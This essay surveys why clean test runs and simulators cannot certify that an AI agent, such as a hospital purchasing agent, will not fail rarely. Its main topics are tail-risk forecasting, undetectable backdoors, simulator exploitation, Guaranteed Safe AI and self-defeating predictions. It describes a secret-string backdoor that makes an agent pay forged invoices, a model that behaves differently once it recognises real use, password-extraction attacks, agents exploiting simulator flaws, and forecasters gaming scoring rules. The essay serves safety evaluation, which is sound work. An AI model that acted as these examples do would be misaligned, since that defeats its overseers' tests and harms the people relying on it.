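The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction above a given score falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. In the invented example below, this factor is two thirds, so the exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67.

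| How rare the email is | Probability that the agent pays | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

An agent like this would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 emails, but a million emails would probably include one that triggers a payment about 6.5% of the time. Small risks can also add up when no single email is likely to trigger a payment. If each of 10,000 emails has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one payment is 63%.

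Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the scores.

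They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions, with an average error of only 0.06 orders of magnitude. This test is closer to the hospital's concern, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the right option may act differently in open-ended work.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the straight line continues beyond the measured scores. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They suggest it could extend to billions of queries, because that lengthens the line only slightly on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

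### Tests of these forecasts in 2026

Later results are mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. This was a fairly easy test because the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so a random split would put versions of nearly every question in both parts.

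Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, using real prompts that a public collection of chats had marked as toxic. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

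The error can also go the other way. In simulations with one small model and a similar score, the average forecast was too low when it was based on 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores approach a ceiling that the straight line doesn't account for. Testers therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

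The most worrying errors occur when a rare type of input is missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by instructing a model to keep a password secret and then sending it prompts that tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the sample contained none, the forecast reflected only the ordinary prompts and missed the worst ones. A better forecasting method cannot solve this if a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones.

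One proposal is to train the model until its worst cases lie on the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. The first attempt with the toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal but reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

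Other researchers make rare failures easier to observe instead of extrapolating to them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) divide a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce one that exceeds the limit, the overall probability is 0.1%, but each stage only requires estimating a 10% chance. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and they applied it to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and the results varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. They warn against treating the probabilities as expected rates in real use.

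*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is writing, by spending more samples on unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards the failure. Such methods can save a lot of computing, but a search for inputs that trigger a failure may find nothing. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this often happens with the rarest failures, and the estimated probability then falls to zero. Testers could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

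### Where more runs stop helping

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 100 scenarios and ran each ten times with small variations. If the ten runs of a scenario always turn out alike, the 1,000 runs count as only 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. More generally, if each scenario is run *k* times and the outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs count as roughly *n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs count as about 182, for a bound of 1.6%. The correlation may well be high, since the coding agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment solved some problems reliably and never solved others. The testers would learn more from 900 new scenarios than from a million more runs of the old ones.

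New scenarios help only if they resemble what the agent will meet. Suppose 1% of real quarters include an event missing from the testers' scenarios, such as the bankruptcy of a main supplier. The agent might fail in all of those quarters, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.3%, even after 1,000 clean runs. A million more clean runs of the same kind would remove most of the 0.3% that the first 1,000 left possible, but none of the 1%.

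Test inputs drawn from real use can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues compared ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour from week to week and found that they often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. Small changes matter most for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two common measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough.

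Short runs provide little evidence about failures that develop slowly. If a thousand ten-day runs are all clean, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03% per day, or about 2.7% over 90 days, but only if the agent is as likely to fail on day 70 as on day 7. An agent that slowly runs down the hospital's stock of an antidote does not meet this condition. Butler and Finelli note that when the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, starting from a random state that the system could have reached by then. Testing day 70 at the hospital therefore requires a realistic stock list and agent memory for that day, and the surest way to get them is to run the first 69 days.

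This may matter less for chatbots. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a conversation instead of a single reply. A purchasing agent has far more opportunity to build up a problem, because its orders depend on one another.

### Failures that depend on a secret input

A failure might also depend on one exact input. Suppose somebody has altered the agent so that it pays any invoice containing a particular string of 20 random lower-case letters. There are 26^20 such strings, or about 2 × 10^28, so testers who don't know the right one will practically never find it by chance. (A model that recognises tests could behave in a similar way, with any sign of real use as its trigger.)

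The rule of three still holds here. The altered agent's failure rate on randomly drawn invoices is close to zero, as the clean runs suggest. But the fraudster doesn't draw an invoice at random, and can cause a failure by sending one letter that contains the right string.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that it can be impossible for testers to detect the alteration in any better way than by guessing. A backdoor is a hidden change that lets whoever knows its secret control the model's output. The paper's first theorem states that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any model in a way that testers cannot feasibly detect by sending inputs and observing outputs. With any realistic amount of computing power, they have only a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

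The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time without the secret key. This assumption is unproven but standard in cryptography, and much of the security of online banking depends on it. If it were false, the hospital would have problems with its payments whichever agent it used.

In a second theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that testers cannot detect the backdoor even if they can inspect everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. This proof applies only to certain learning methods based on random features, which are much simpler than the training of a large language model. The first theorem does not extend to testers with this access, because someone who can read the model's code might notice the added part.

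Both theorems concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as invoices marked "pay" or "reject". They also assume that somebody plants the backdoor deliberately, so they don't imply that ordinary training produces one by accident. The hospital can consider a planted backdoor unlikely if it trusts the developer and everyone else who handled the model, but no number of clean runs can substitute for that trust.

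## What must be specified: the simulated world and the harm

An agent from an honest vendor can also pass every test and then fail in the hospital. The replica may lack the event that triggers the failure, or the failure may occur in the replica but go undetected because nobody defined it as harm. Testers have to specify both the simulated world and what counts as harm before the first run. Both descriptions will have gaps, and how much a gap matters depends on whether the agent's behaviour leads to something the description leaves out.

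### Many world models for one interface

A full description of the hospital's surroundings would be endless, but the agent knows them only through the replies it receives. Rosas and colleagues build on this fact. Their title, *AI in a vat*, refers to a philosophical puzzle: if a computer supplied a brain in a vat with the right signals, the brain might never notice that it had no body. They use the word interface for the relation between an agent's actions and the outcomes that follow. For every sequence of actions *a*₀, ..., *a*ₜ, the interface gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes *y*₀, ..., *y*ₜ:

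*p*(*y*₀, ..., *y*ₜ | *a*₀, ..., *a*ₜ)

A world model is a mechanism that produces these probabilities. Its hidden state changes from step to step and determines how likely each outcome is after each action. Many different world models can generate the same interface. No agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart from inside, because they all return the same replies with the same probabilities. The testers can therefore pick whichever model suits them.

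One way to get a cheaper model is to merge states that behave alike. Two states can merge if they meet two conditions:

- whatever the agent does, both states give every outcome the same probability;
- whatever the agent does, both states are equally likely to lead into each group of merged states.

Rosas and colleagues prove that merging such states leaves the interface exactly as it was.

Suppose a supplier ships catheters from either a northern or a southern warehouse, and the hospital never learns which. The agent orders one box a day, and the box has a 50% chance of arriving late from either warehouse. Every night there is a 10% chance that the supplier switches to the other warehouse. This model has two states, north and south. We can replace them with a single state that produces a late box half the time, because both states make a late box equally likely and both always lead to one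 of the same two states. In either model, the probability of five late boxes in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Now suppose the northern warehouse is on time 90% of the time and the southern one only 10%, and that either is equally likely at the start. The chance of a late box on any day is still 50%. But the supplier usually stays with the same warehouse, so late boxes now come in streaks, and the probability of five in a row rises to 20%. The two states no longer meet the first condition. A model that merged them anyway would give the agent a supplier that is much easier to deal with than the real one.

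Merging can save a lot of memory. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that handles a deck of cards with 13! possible arrangements, about 6.2 billion. The robot can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the bottom, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. They replace the arrangements with counts of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 169 states. These counts don't capture the fact that the colours repeat in the same order once the robot has gone through the whole deck, but even a model that records every colour since the last shuffle needs only about 16,000 states.

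The smallest model is often hard to understand. Merging doesn't always produce it, and Rosas and colleagues show that allowing quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but may be negative, sometimes gives a smaller model than merging does. Such a model still gives correct probabilities for everything the agent observes. But its internal state can't be interpreted, since a −20% chance that the supplier is using the southern warehouse means nothing, and a computer can't pick a state at random using negative probabilities.

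Other purposes need other models. To find out what an agent could learn about the supplier, the testers would use a model that groups together all histories with the same implications for the future. For the two warehouses, this model tracks the probability of the southern one given the deliveries so far, which can take far more than two values. To trace a shortage back to its cause, the testers would want a model that also runs backwards in time, and not every interface allows one.

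### What the compression takes for granted

Rosas and colleagues start from a correct interface and leave approximate models to future work. The hospital has only its records, not the correct interface. If the testers checked only the share of late deliveries, they would find 50% for both suppliers above and build the same one-state model for each.

Longer records would reveal the streaks, but a simulated interface also has to respond to actions that nobody has tried. Even if the agent only decided each day whether to order from this supplier, 90 days would allow 2^90 possible sequences of decisions, or about 10^27. The records show how suppliers responded to human purchasers, who presumably never sent anyone forty small orders in one morning. If an agent might do that, the testers have to guess how the supplier would respond.

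A wrong guess about the interface can also help the agent recognise the replica as a test, because the guarantee that it cannot tell the replica from the real environment holds only when the interface is right.

### Systems that profit from simulator errors

Gaps in the records matter because systems that learn inside a simulator often move toward such gaps. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures by repeatedly keeping the ones with the best scores. When Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could swim, some of them gained their scores from flaws in the simulated physics. In another experiment, the size of the simulation's time step depended on the creature's body. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps too large for the simulator to handle well.

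*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains why designers fail to anticipate such tricks. They leave many constraints implicit because human players would respect them through common sense, but only the constraints in the code bind an AI agent. In one of its examples, agents trying to win a game of hide-and-seek found weaknesses in the simulator's physics.

Selection can produce this effect even if the errors are random. Suppose a vendor compares 1,000 ordering strategies in the replica, each of which would really save the hospital €10,000 a month. The replica's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of €1,000. The strategy with the best score will appear to save about €13,200 a month, and the vendor will choose it because of its error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this outcome as inevitable when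 a powerful learning algorithm trains in an imperfect simulator, and no amount of data makes a simulator perfect.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a team that trained neural networks on recordings of a walking robot to simulate its surroundings. These simulators were accurate on recordings not used in training. The team then used them to train policies, the programs that control the robot. With these policies, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the simulators ended in a fall, but all 80 episodes outside them did.

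None of the 10,000 rows of training data showed a fall, so the simulators could not learn what one looks like. Even when given the true history of a run that was about to end in a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a reference policy. A purchasing simulator could fail in the same way. If a hospital has never recorded a fraud, a simulator trained on its records will probably never send the agent a forged invoice, and its accuracy on ordinary weeks will not reveal the gap.

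The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that an attacker can deliberately exploit whatever a simulator leaves out. It adds that these omissions are more serious in learned world models, because the argument that the system is safe may rest on the learned predictor itself.

Simulator errors can also make a good system look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) tested more than ten robot-control models on five benchmarks and found that the simulator often threw an object out of its container after the robot had put it in. The physics engine had registered an overlap of about two centimetres between the object and the container's thin wall, although the two were not touching. Even the benchmarks' own scripted demonstrations failed this way. After a repair to the simulator, five models ranked in the same order in simulation as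 on a real robot.

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish that learned to swim in a simulator with no wake and a motor model that barely resembled the real motor. The real fish still reached its targets, recovered from disturbances and followed its course. The team had restricted the policy's commands to moderate movements, for which the simulator was roughly valid. They suspect that an unrestricted policy would have exploited whatever the simulator could not penalise, but they never tested one on the real fish.

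The hospital could likewise limit the agent to suppliers and order sizes that its records cover well, which would make the replica a better guide to what the agent does. The testers also benefit from using the replica only for testing, because then nobody has selected the agent for its score there. They lose this benefit if the vendor keeps adjusting the agent in the replica until it passes.

Another remedy, from *Theoretical Foundations*, treats building a simulator as a game. One player adjusts the simulator, while the other looks for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real world. This concentrates repairs on the errors a policy could exploit. But measuring a policy's real value requires real-world evidence, and the sandbox was supposed to remove the need to gather that evidence for a policy that empties the hospital's account.

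### Conditions for a simulation with a certified error

For some problems, a computer can calculate an answer together with a guaranteed limit on its error. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, proposes four conditions that such a problem has to meet:

1. Finite specifiability: a finite text can state the domain, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantity of interest and the tolerated error.
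2. Stability: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes by a small and computable amount when the data change slightly.
3. Approximability: finer and finer calculations converge on the true solution at a known rate.
4. Certifiability: some procedure can calculate, in finite time, an upper limit on the error of a particular result, and this limit is within the tolerance.

The fourth condition is separate from the third because a calculation can be close to the truth even if no one can prove it. For problems that meet all four, the total error is at most the sum of *L*ₖ × *ε*ₖ over all steps *k*, where *ε*ₖ is the error that step *k* introduces and *L*ₖ is the largest factor by which later steps can magnify it. In a chaotic system this factor grows exponentially with time, so the error bound is usually too large to be useful for a calculation that runs past the prediction horizon.

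Yang built a system in which one AI agent writes the specification, another writes and runs the simulation code, and a "judge" checks the other conditions. Twelve outside scientists submitted 72 problems from their own research, and the system solved 89% of them with the judge and 53% without it. Across all 134 test cases, the judge reduced the share of wrong answers that nobody noticed from 42% to 1.5%. The remaining errors clustered near bifurcation points, where a slight change in conditions can switch a system to a different pattern of behavior. Yang is the sole author and works for a company, so the results should be checked independently.

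The problems came from fields with established equations, such as medical imaging and combustion. The hospital does not meet this first condition, because nobody has an equation that predicts a fraudster's next email. Even where equations exist, the certificate covers only how close the computer's answer is to their true solution. Yang acknowledges that the error limit depends on a correct specification, which a language model writes in this system. If the specification describes the wrong supplier, the certificate will not reveal the mistake.

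### A check finds only what it looks for

The testers also have to specify what their software should look for in the runs. Suppose it flags payments on forged invoices, payments above €5,000 and days without a cancer drug. The agent might pass all three checks while switching the hospital to cheaper latex gloves, to which some of the nurses are allergic. More runs would not reveal this, because none of the checks covers it and the simulation doesn't model allergic reactions. The testers' first difficulty is writing a precise definition of harm. Even if they had one, Rice's theorem would rule out a single procedure that applies it correctly to every program.

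Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the problem to employment and business contracts. No contract specifies what to do in every situation, and perhaps none could. People manage because they also rely on things the contract doesn't mention, such as the law and the customs of their trade. A human purchasing clerk whose contract asks for lower costs understands that this does not include buying gloves that give the nurses a rash. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals developers write for AI systems are unavoidably incomplete too, and propose research into systems that can fill the gaps as people do.

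### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a simple mathematical model of the problem. A person wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

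Suppose the hospital's total benefit is the sum of four scores, for savings, delivery speed, product quality and the size of the reserve stock. No score can fall below zero. Because resources are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, a constraint Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use in an example about recommending online content. The agent's objective includes only savings and speed.

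| | Savings | Speed | Quality | Reserve | Agent's objective | Benefit to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent does what the hospital wants, and a test that stopped midway would show a clear improvement. After that, the agent's objective keeps rising while the hospital's benefit falls below its starting level.

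The first theorem is that if the machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. This would improve its score, so it would not have settled yet.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of benefit *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. Then, for any *u*, however low, pursuing any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push the benefit down to *u* or below, provided that attribute can fall far enough. The loss stayed small in the table because nothing there could fall below zero.

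These are strong assumptions. The machine must pursue its objective without limit and be able to affect the attributes that the objective leaves out. A purchasing agent built on a language model probably doesn't optimise so relentlessly, and may well keep a reserve because purchasers usually do. The theorem better describes a system trained for a long time on one score. It concerns objectives rather than checks, but checks become an objective when a vendor trains an agent until it passes them all.

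The theorem also assumes that nobody ever changes the objective. One option is to have the machine hold the omitted attributes constant, so that whatever improves its objective improves the person's benefit by the same amount, but this is difficult when nobody has a list of those attributes. The other option is to revise the objective regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective containing the attributes that currently matter most leads to real improvement, as long as the machine wastes no resources and the world has not changed much since the last revision. Without the assumption about waste, the person's safest choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. For the hospital, a monthly review would help only if the agent cannot run down the reserve in less than a month.

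### Guaranteed Safe AI: a proof relative to a model

The most ambitious constructive response to these problems comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of the most safety-critical AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to do. Such a guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, including how uncertain that description is;
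- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The lowest grade of actual world model is a trained simulator that nobody understands, such as a language model that invents replies from a hospital's suppliers. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people might want. For the verifier, ordinary test suites rank near the bottom, and a proof short enough for people to read ranks at the top.

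A successful proof would establish that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. Unlike clean test runs, it would cover situations that nobody has tried. But it holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* per step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

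(1 − *ε*)^*n*

If the chance of error is 0.1% per day, a proof about the hospital's 90 days would hold with a probability of at least 91%, but at 1% per day the guaranteed minimum falls to 40%. The formula is correct, but using it requires a value for the daily chance of error, *ε*. If *ε* is very small, it is again difficult to establish from a limited number of observations.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model should list a range of possible behaviours for people, without having to predict which will occur, and that the verifier should show that the system is safe for all of them. Suppose the hospital uses at most 20 boxes of gloves a day and its supplier delivers within seven days. If the agent orders 400 boxes the moment the stock falls to 200, the hospital will use at most 140 before they arrive, so at least 60 will remain. This holds for every pattern of patients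 and deliveries within those limits, even a chaotic one.

Such a proof would require the agent to act cautiously, reordering when 600 boxes were left to allow for deliveries that take up to 30 days. If a strike delays a delivery for 40 days, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to monitor systems while they run, and to hand control over to a safe backup as soon as the world stops matching the model. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, because a proof about one week needs fewer assumptions than a proof about all time.

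### The dispute over formal verification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can establish much about the physical world. It derives conclusions from a complete set of rules, which exists for a chess game or a small program but not for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with complete rules, Dickson argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading researchers have mostly dismissed limitations that engineers have known about for decades.

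Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty that somebody has thought of, but an allergy missing from the model doesn't widen any error margin.

Their second reply is that the AI systems people worry about most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, accurate models of the world must be possible too. But a system that sees the results of its actions can correct its course as it goes, like the pinball player, without predicting very far ahead. An accurate model that exists only inside an AI system, in a form nobody can read, is also of little use for a proof that people have to trust.

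Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. This is their best argument. When the hospital approves an agent after 1,000 clean runs, it too assumes that suppliers deliver within a reasonable time, but nobody has stated the assumption, so nobody checks it. Dickson's objection applies to presenting a proof as certainty about the real world, but is much weaker against using proofs to find out which assumptions safety depends on.

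The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early applications. They also describe a more ambitious version that would reject any sequence someone could use to make a substance harmful to health. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker compares one biological proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of our genetic material does. Both sides can be right because the two machines need very different specifications. The first only has to compare a sequence with a list, while the second needs a model of how molecules affect the human body.

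The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. One advocate of formal methods accepted most of Dickson's specific points and agreed that the limited use of these methods so far suggests serious obstacles. He expects that to change because AI systems will become much better at mathematics, and because society will need stronger guarantees against the far more powerful adversaries it will face over the next decade. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope AI will take over much of the expert work that proofs require.

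Better mathematical ability would mainly help the verifier. It would be easier to work out what follows from the assumption that gloves arrive within seven days, but a theorem prover cannot establish whether they will. AI could also help draft world models and specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but people would still have to check the models against the world and the specifications against what they want.

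The three components are therefore likely to advance at different speeds, and the work of the past two years fits this expectation. The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, supported Rosas and Boyd's research on world models. Yang's system automates error limits for problems with known equations, but a simulator trained on a robot's walking data could still miss nearly every fall.

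## When the tested system reacts to the test or the forecast

Astronomers can predict Jupiter's orbit partly because Jupiter does not respond to predictions. A purchasing agent might change its behavior if it reads the testers' report, and so might the nurses and suppliers around it. The agent might also notice that it is in a replica and behave differently there. Either reaction can make a forecast wrong even when the simulation is otherwise accurate.

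### A prediction that defeats itself

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe the simplest case. A predictor has to say which of two options, 0 or 1, an agent will choose. It must print its prediction *P* at a fixed time before the agent makes its choice *A*, and it succeeds if *P* = *A*. The agent sees the printed number and always chooses the other one, so *A* = not-*P*. A successful prediction would have to satisfy

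*P* = not-*P*

which is impossible. The agent needs neither free will nor intelligence for this. A few lines of code could make the purchasing agent look up the prediction for Monday's glove order and do the reverse.

Turing used a similar trick in his halting proof, but this argument does not depend on any limit on computing. Rummens and Cuypers assume that the predictor knows the exact state of the universe and calculates infinitely fast. Some earlier writers suggested that the predictor and the agent would each try to anticipate the other's next move, and that the faster one would win. The fixed deadline rules this out, because the agent always has time to react after the predictor has committed to a prediction.

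The outcome may still be clear. If the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no consistent answer, anyone who knows this can work out that the agent will choose 1. The predictor can work it out too, but it cannot print 1 without changing the agent's choice to 0. An observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because it would have three equations for three unknowns (the printed prediction, the agent's choice and the observer's own prediction). A predictor inside the universe has three equations but only two unknowns, because its prediction is one of the events that the laws of nature already determine.

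*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues, against Rummens and Cuypers's *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. Rummens and Cuypers would agree for an observer outside the universe, but the testers and their report are inside it.

### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit that holds even when no agent acts to defy the forecast. Wolpert's "inference device" could be a computer together with the scientist who programs it. Someone sets up the device with a question and any information they like, and it then outputs "yes" or "no". The device can infer a fact about the world if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, there is a setup that guarantees the right answer.

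No device can infer everything, because somebody can ask it whether its own display will show "no", and either answer will be wrong. The same problem can arise with a question that doesn't mention the display. In a deterministic universe, somebody can calculate which midnight states follow from all the states in which the display shows "yes" at noon, and ask the device whether the universe will be outside that set at midnight. If the display shows "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside the set, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside it, so the device is wrong either way. It fails even if the programmer has typed in the correct answer beforehand.

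Wolpert's first theorem concerns two devices whose setups are independent, so that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. They cannot both infer each other's conclusions:

1. If the first device can infer the second, it has a setup that makes its conclusion always equal to the second's.
2. If the second can infer the first, it has a setup that makes its conclusion always the opposite of the first's.
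3. Since the setups are independent, somebody could choose both at once.
4. The two conclusions would then have to be equal and opposite.

If the testers had a computer that could infer every yes-or-no decision by the agent, the agent could not also infer every yes-or-no forecast by the testers. This holds however much computing power either side has, and whether or not their surroundings are chaotic.

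However, the theorem concerns guarantees, which a single failure can break, and not how often forecasts will be wrong. Wolpert also proves that for any particular fact, some device can infer it, and he remarks that the limits are often irrelevant because nobody needs answers to every question. The hospital, for example, wants to know whether the agent will pay forged invoices, and the answer normally has little to do with what the testers' screen shows.

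### Forecasts that stay true once people know them

The obvious remedy is to keep the forecast from the agent by leaving the testers' report out of the files and emails it reads, but the separation is never complete. Rummens and Cuypers discuss a version of the paradox, due to the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which nobody tells the agent the prediction, but it has the same information as the predictor and calculates the prediction for itself. To defeat a forecast this way, a purchasing agent would need a great deal of information and a reason to act against the prediction.

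A forecast is harder to keep secret when people have to act on it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it, if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a slightly different prediction leads to a slightly different outcome.

For example, let *p* be the announced chance that the hospital will run short of gloves next week. The staff order more gloves when *p* is higher, so suppose the real chance is 0.4 − 0.6*p*. Announcing 40% would reduce the real chance to 16%, making the forecast wrong. Announcing 25% would make it 0.4 − 0.15, or 25%, which matches the forecast. A prediction that remains true after it is announced is called a fixed point.

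If the real chance of an event depends continuously on the announced chance, at least one forecast will be correct after it is announced. On a graph of the real chance against the announced chance, the curve runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. For predictions with several quantities, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

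A reaction that jumps may have no fixed point. Suppose the hospital does nothing if the announced chance is below 30%, which leaves the real chance at 40%. If the announced chance is 30% or higher, it buys a large reserve, which reduces the real chance to 5%. Every announcement is then wrong, because the real chance always falls on the other side of 30%. The contrary agent defeats its predictor in the same way, by jumping from one choice to the other. If it instead picked each option with the probability the predictor had announced for the other, an announcement of 50% would be correct.

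Later papers differ on how far the result extends. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that social events can always be predicted accurately and with efficient computation, however the predictions influence the data. Its standard of accuracy builds on outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a given set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. This standard applies to a whole series of predictions, so meeting it does not guarantee a correct prediction of a single choice made to contradict the forecast.

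Even where a fixed point exists, a forecasting system trained for accuracy may not announce it. Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that when the forecast does influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point, because the forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict.

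Imagine that the nurses hoard gloves when they hear of a shortage, so the real chance is *c* = 0.1 + 0.6*p*. The fixed point is again 25%. A common scoring rule penalises the squared error, and the expected penalty is

*c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*²

At the fixed point of 25%, the expected penalty is 0.1875. Announcing 0% prevents hoarding and lowers the real chance to 10%, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.1, so the forecaster scores better by making a false forecast. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine a training method that removes this incentive. The method treats the real chance, *c*, as a constant when it adjusts the forecast, *p*. The penalty is then lowest where *p* = *c*, so if training converges, it converges to 25%.

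### When the hospital acts on its own forecast

Most forecasts of an agent's behaviour will probably change what happens, because people commission them to decide how to act. If the testers predict that the agent will order the wrong catheters twice a quarter, the hospital may ask a clerk to check every catheter order. The clerk then catches the mistakes before they reach the wards, and the forecast looks too pessimistic. If the testers predict almost no mistakes, the hospital may move the clerk to another job, and errors that the clerk would have caught then do harm. A forecaster's record can therefore mislead, because a useful warning may look false and a poor forecast may come true because people believed it.

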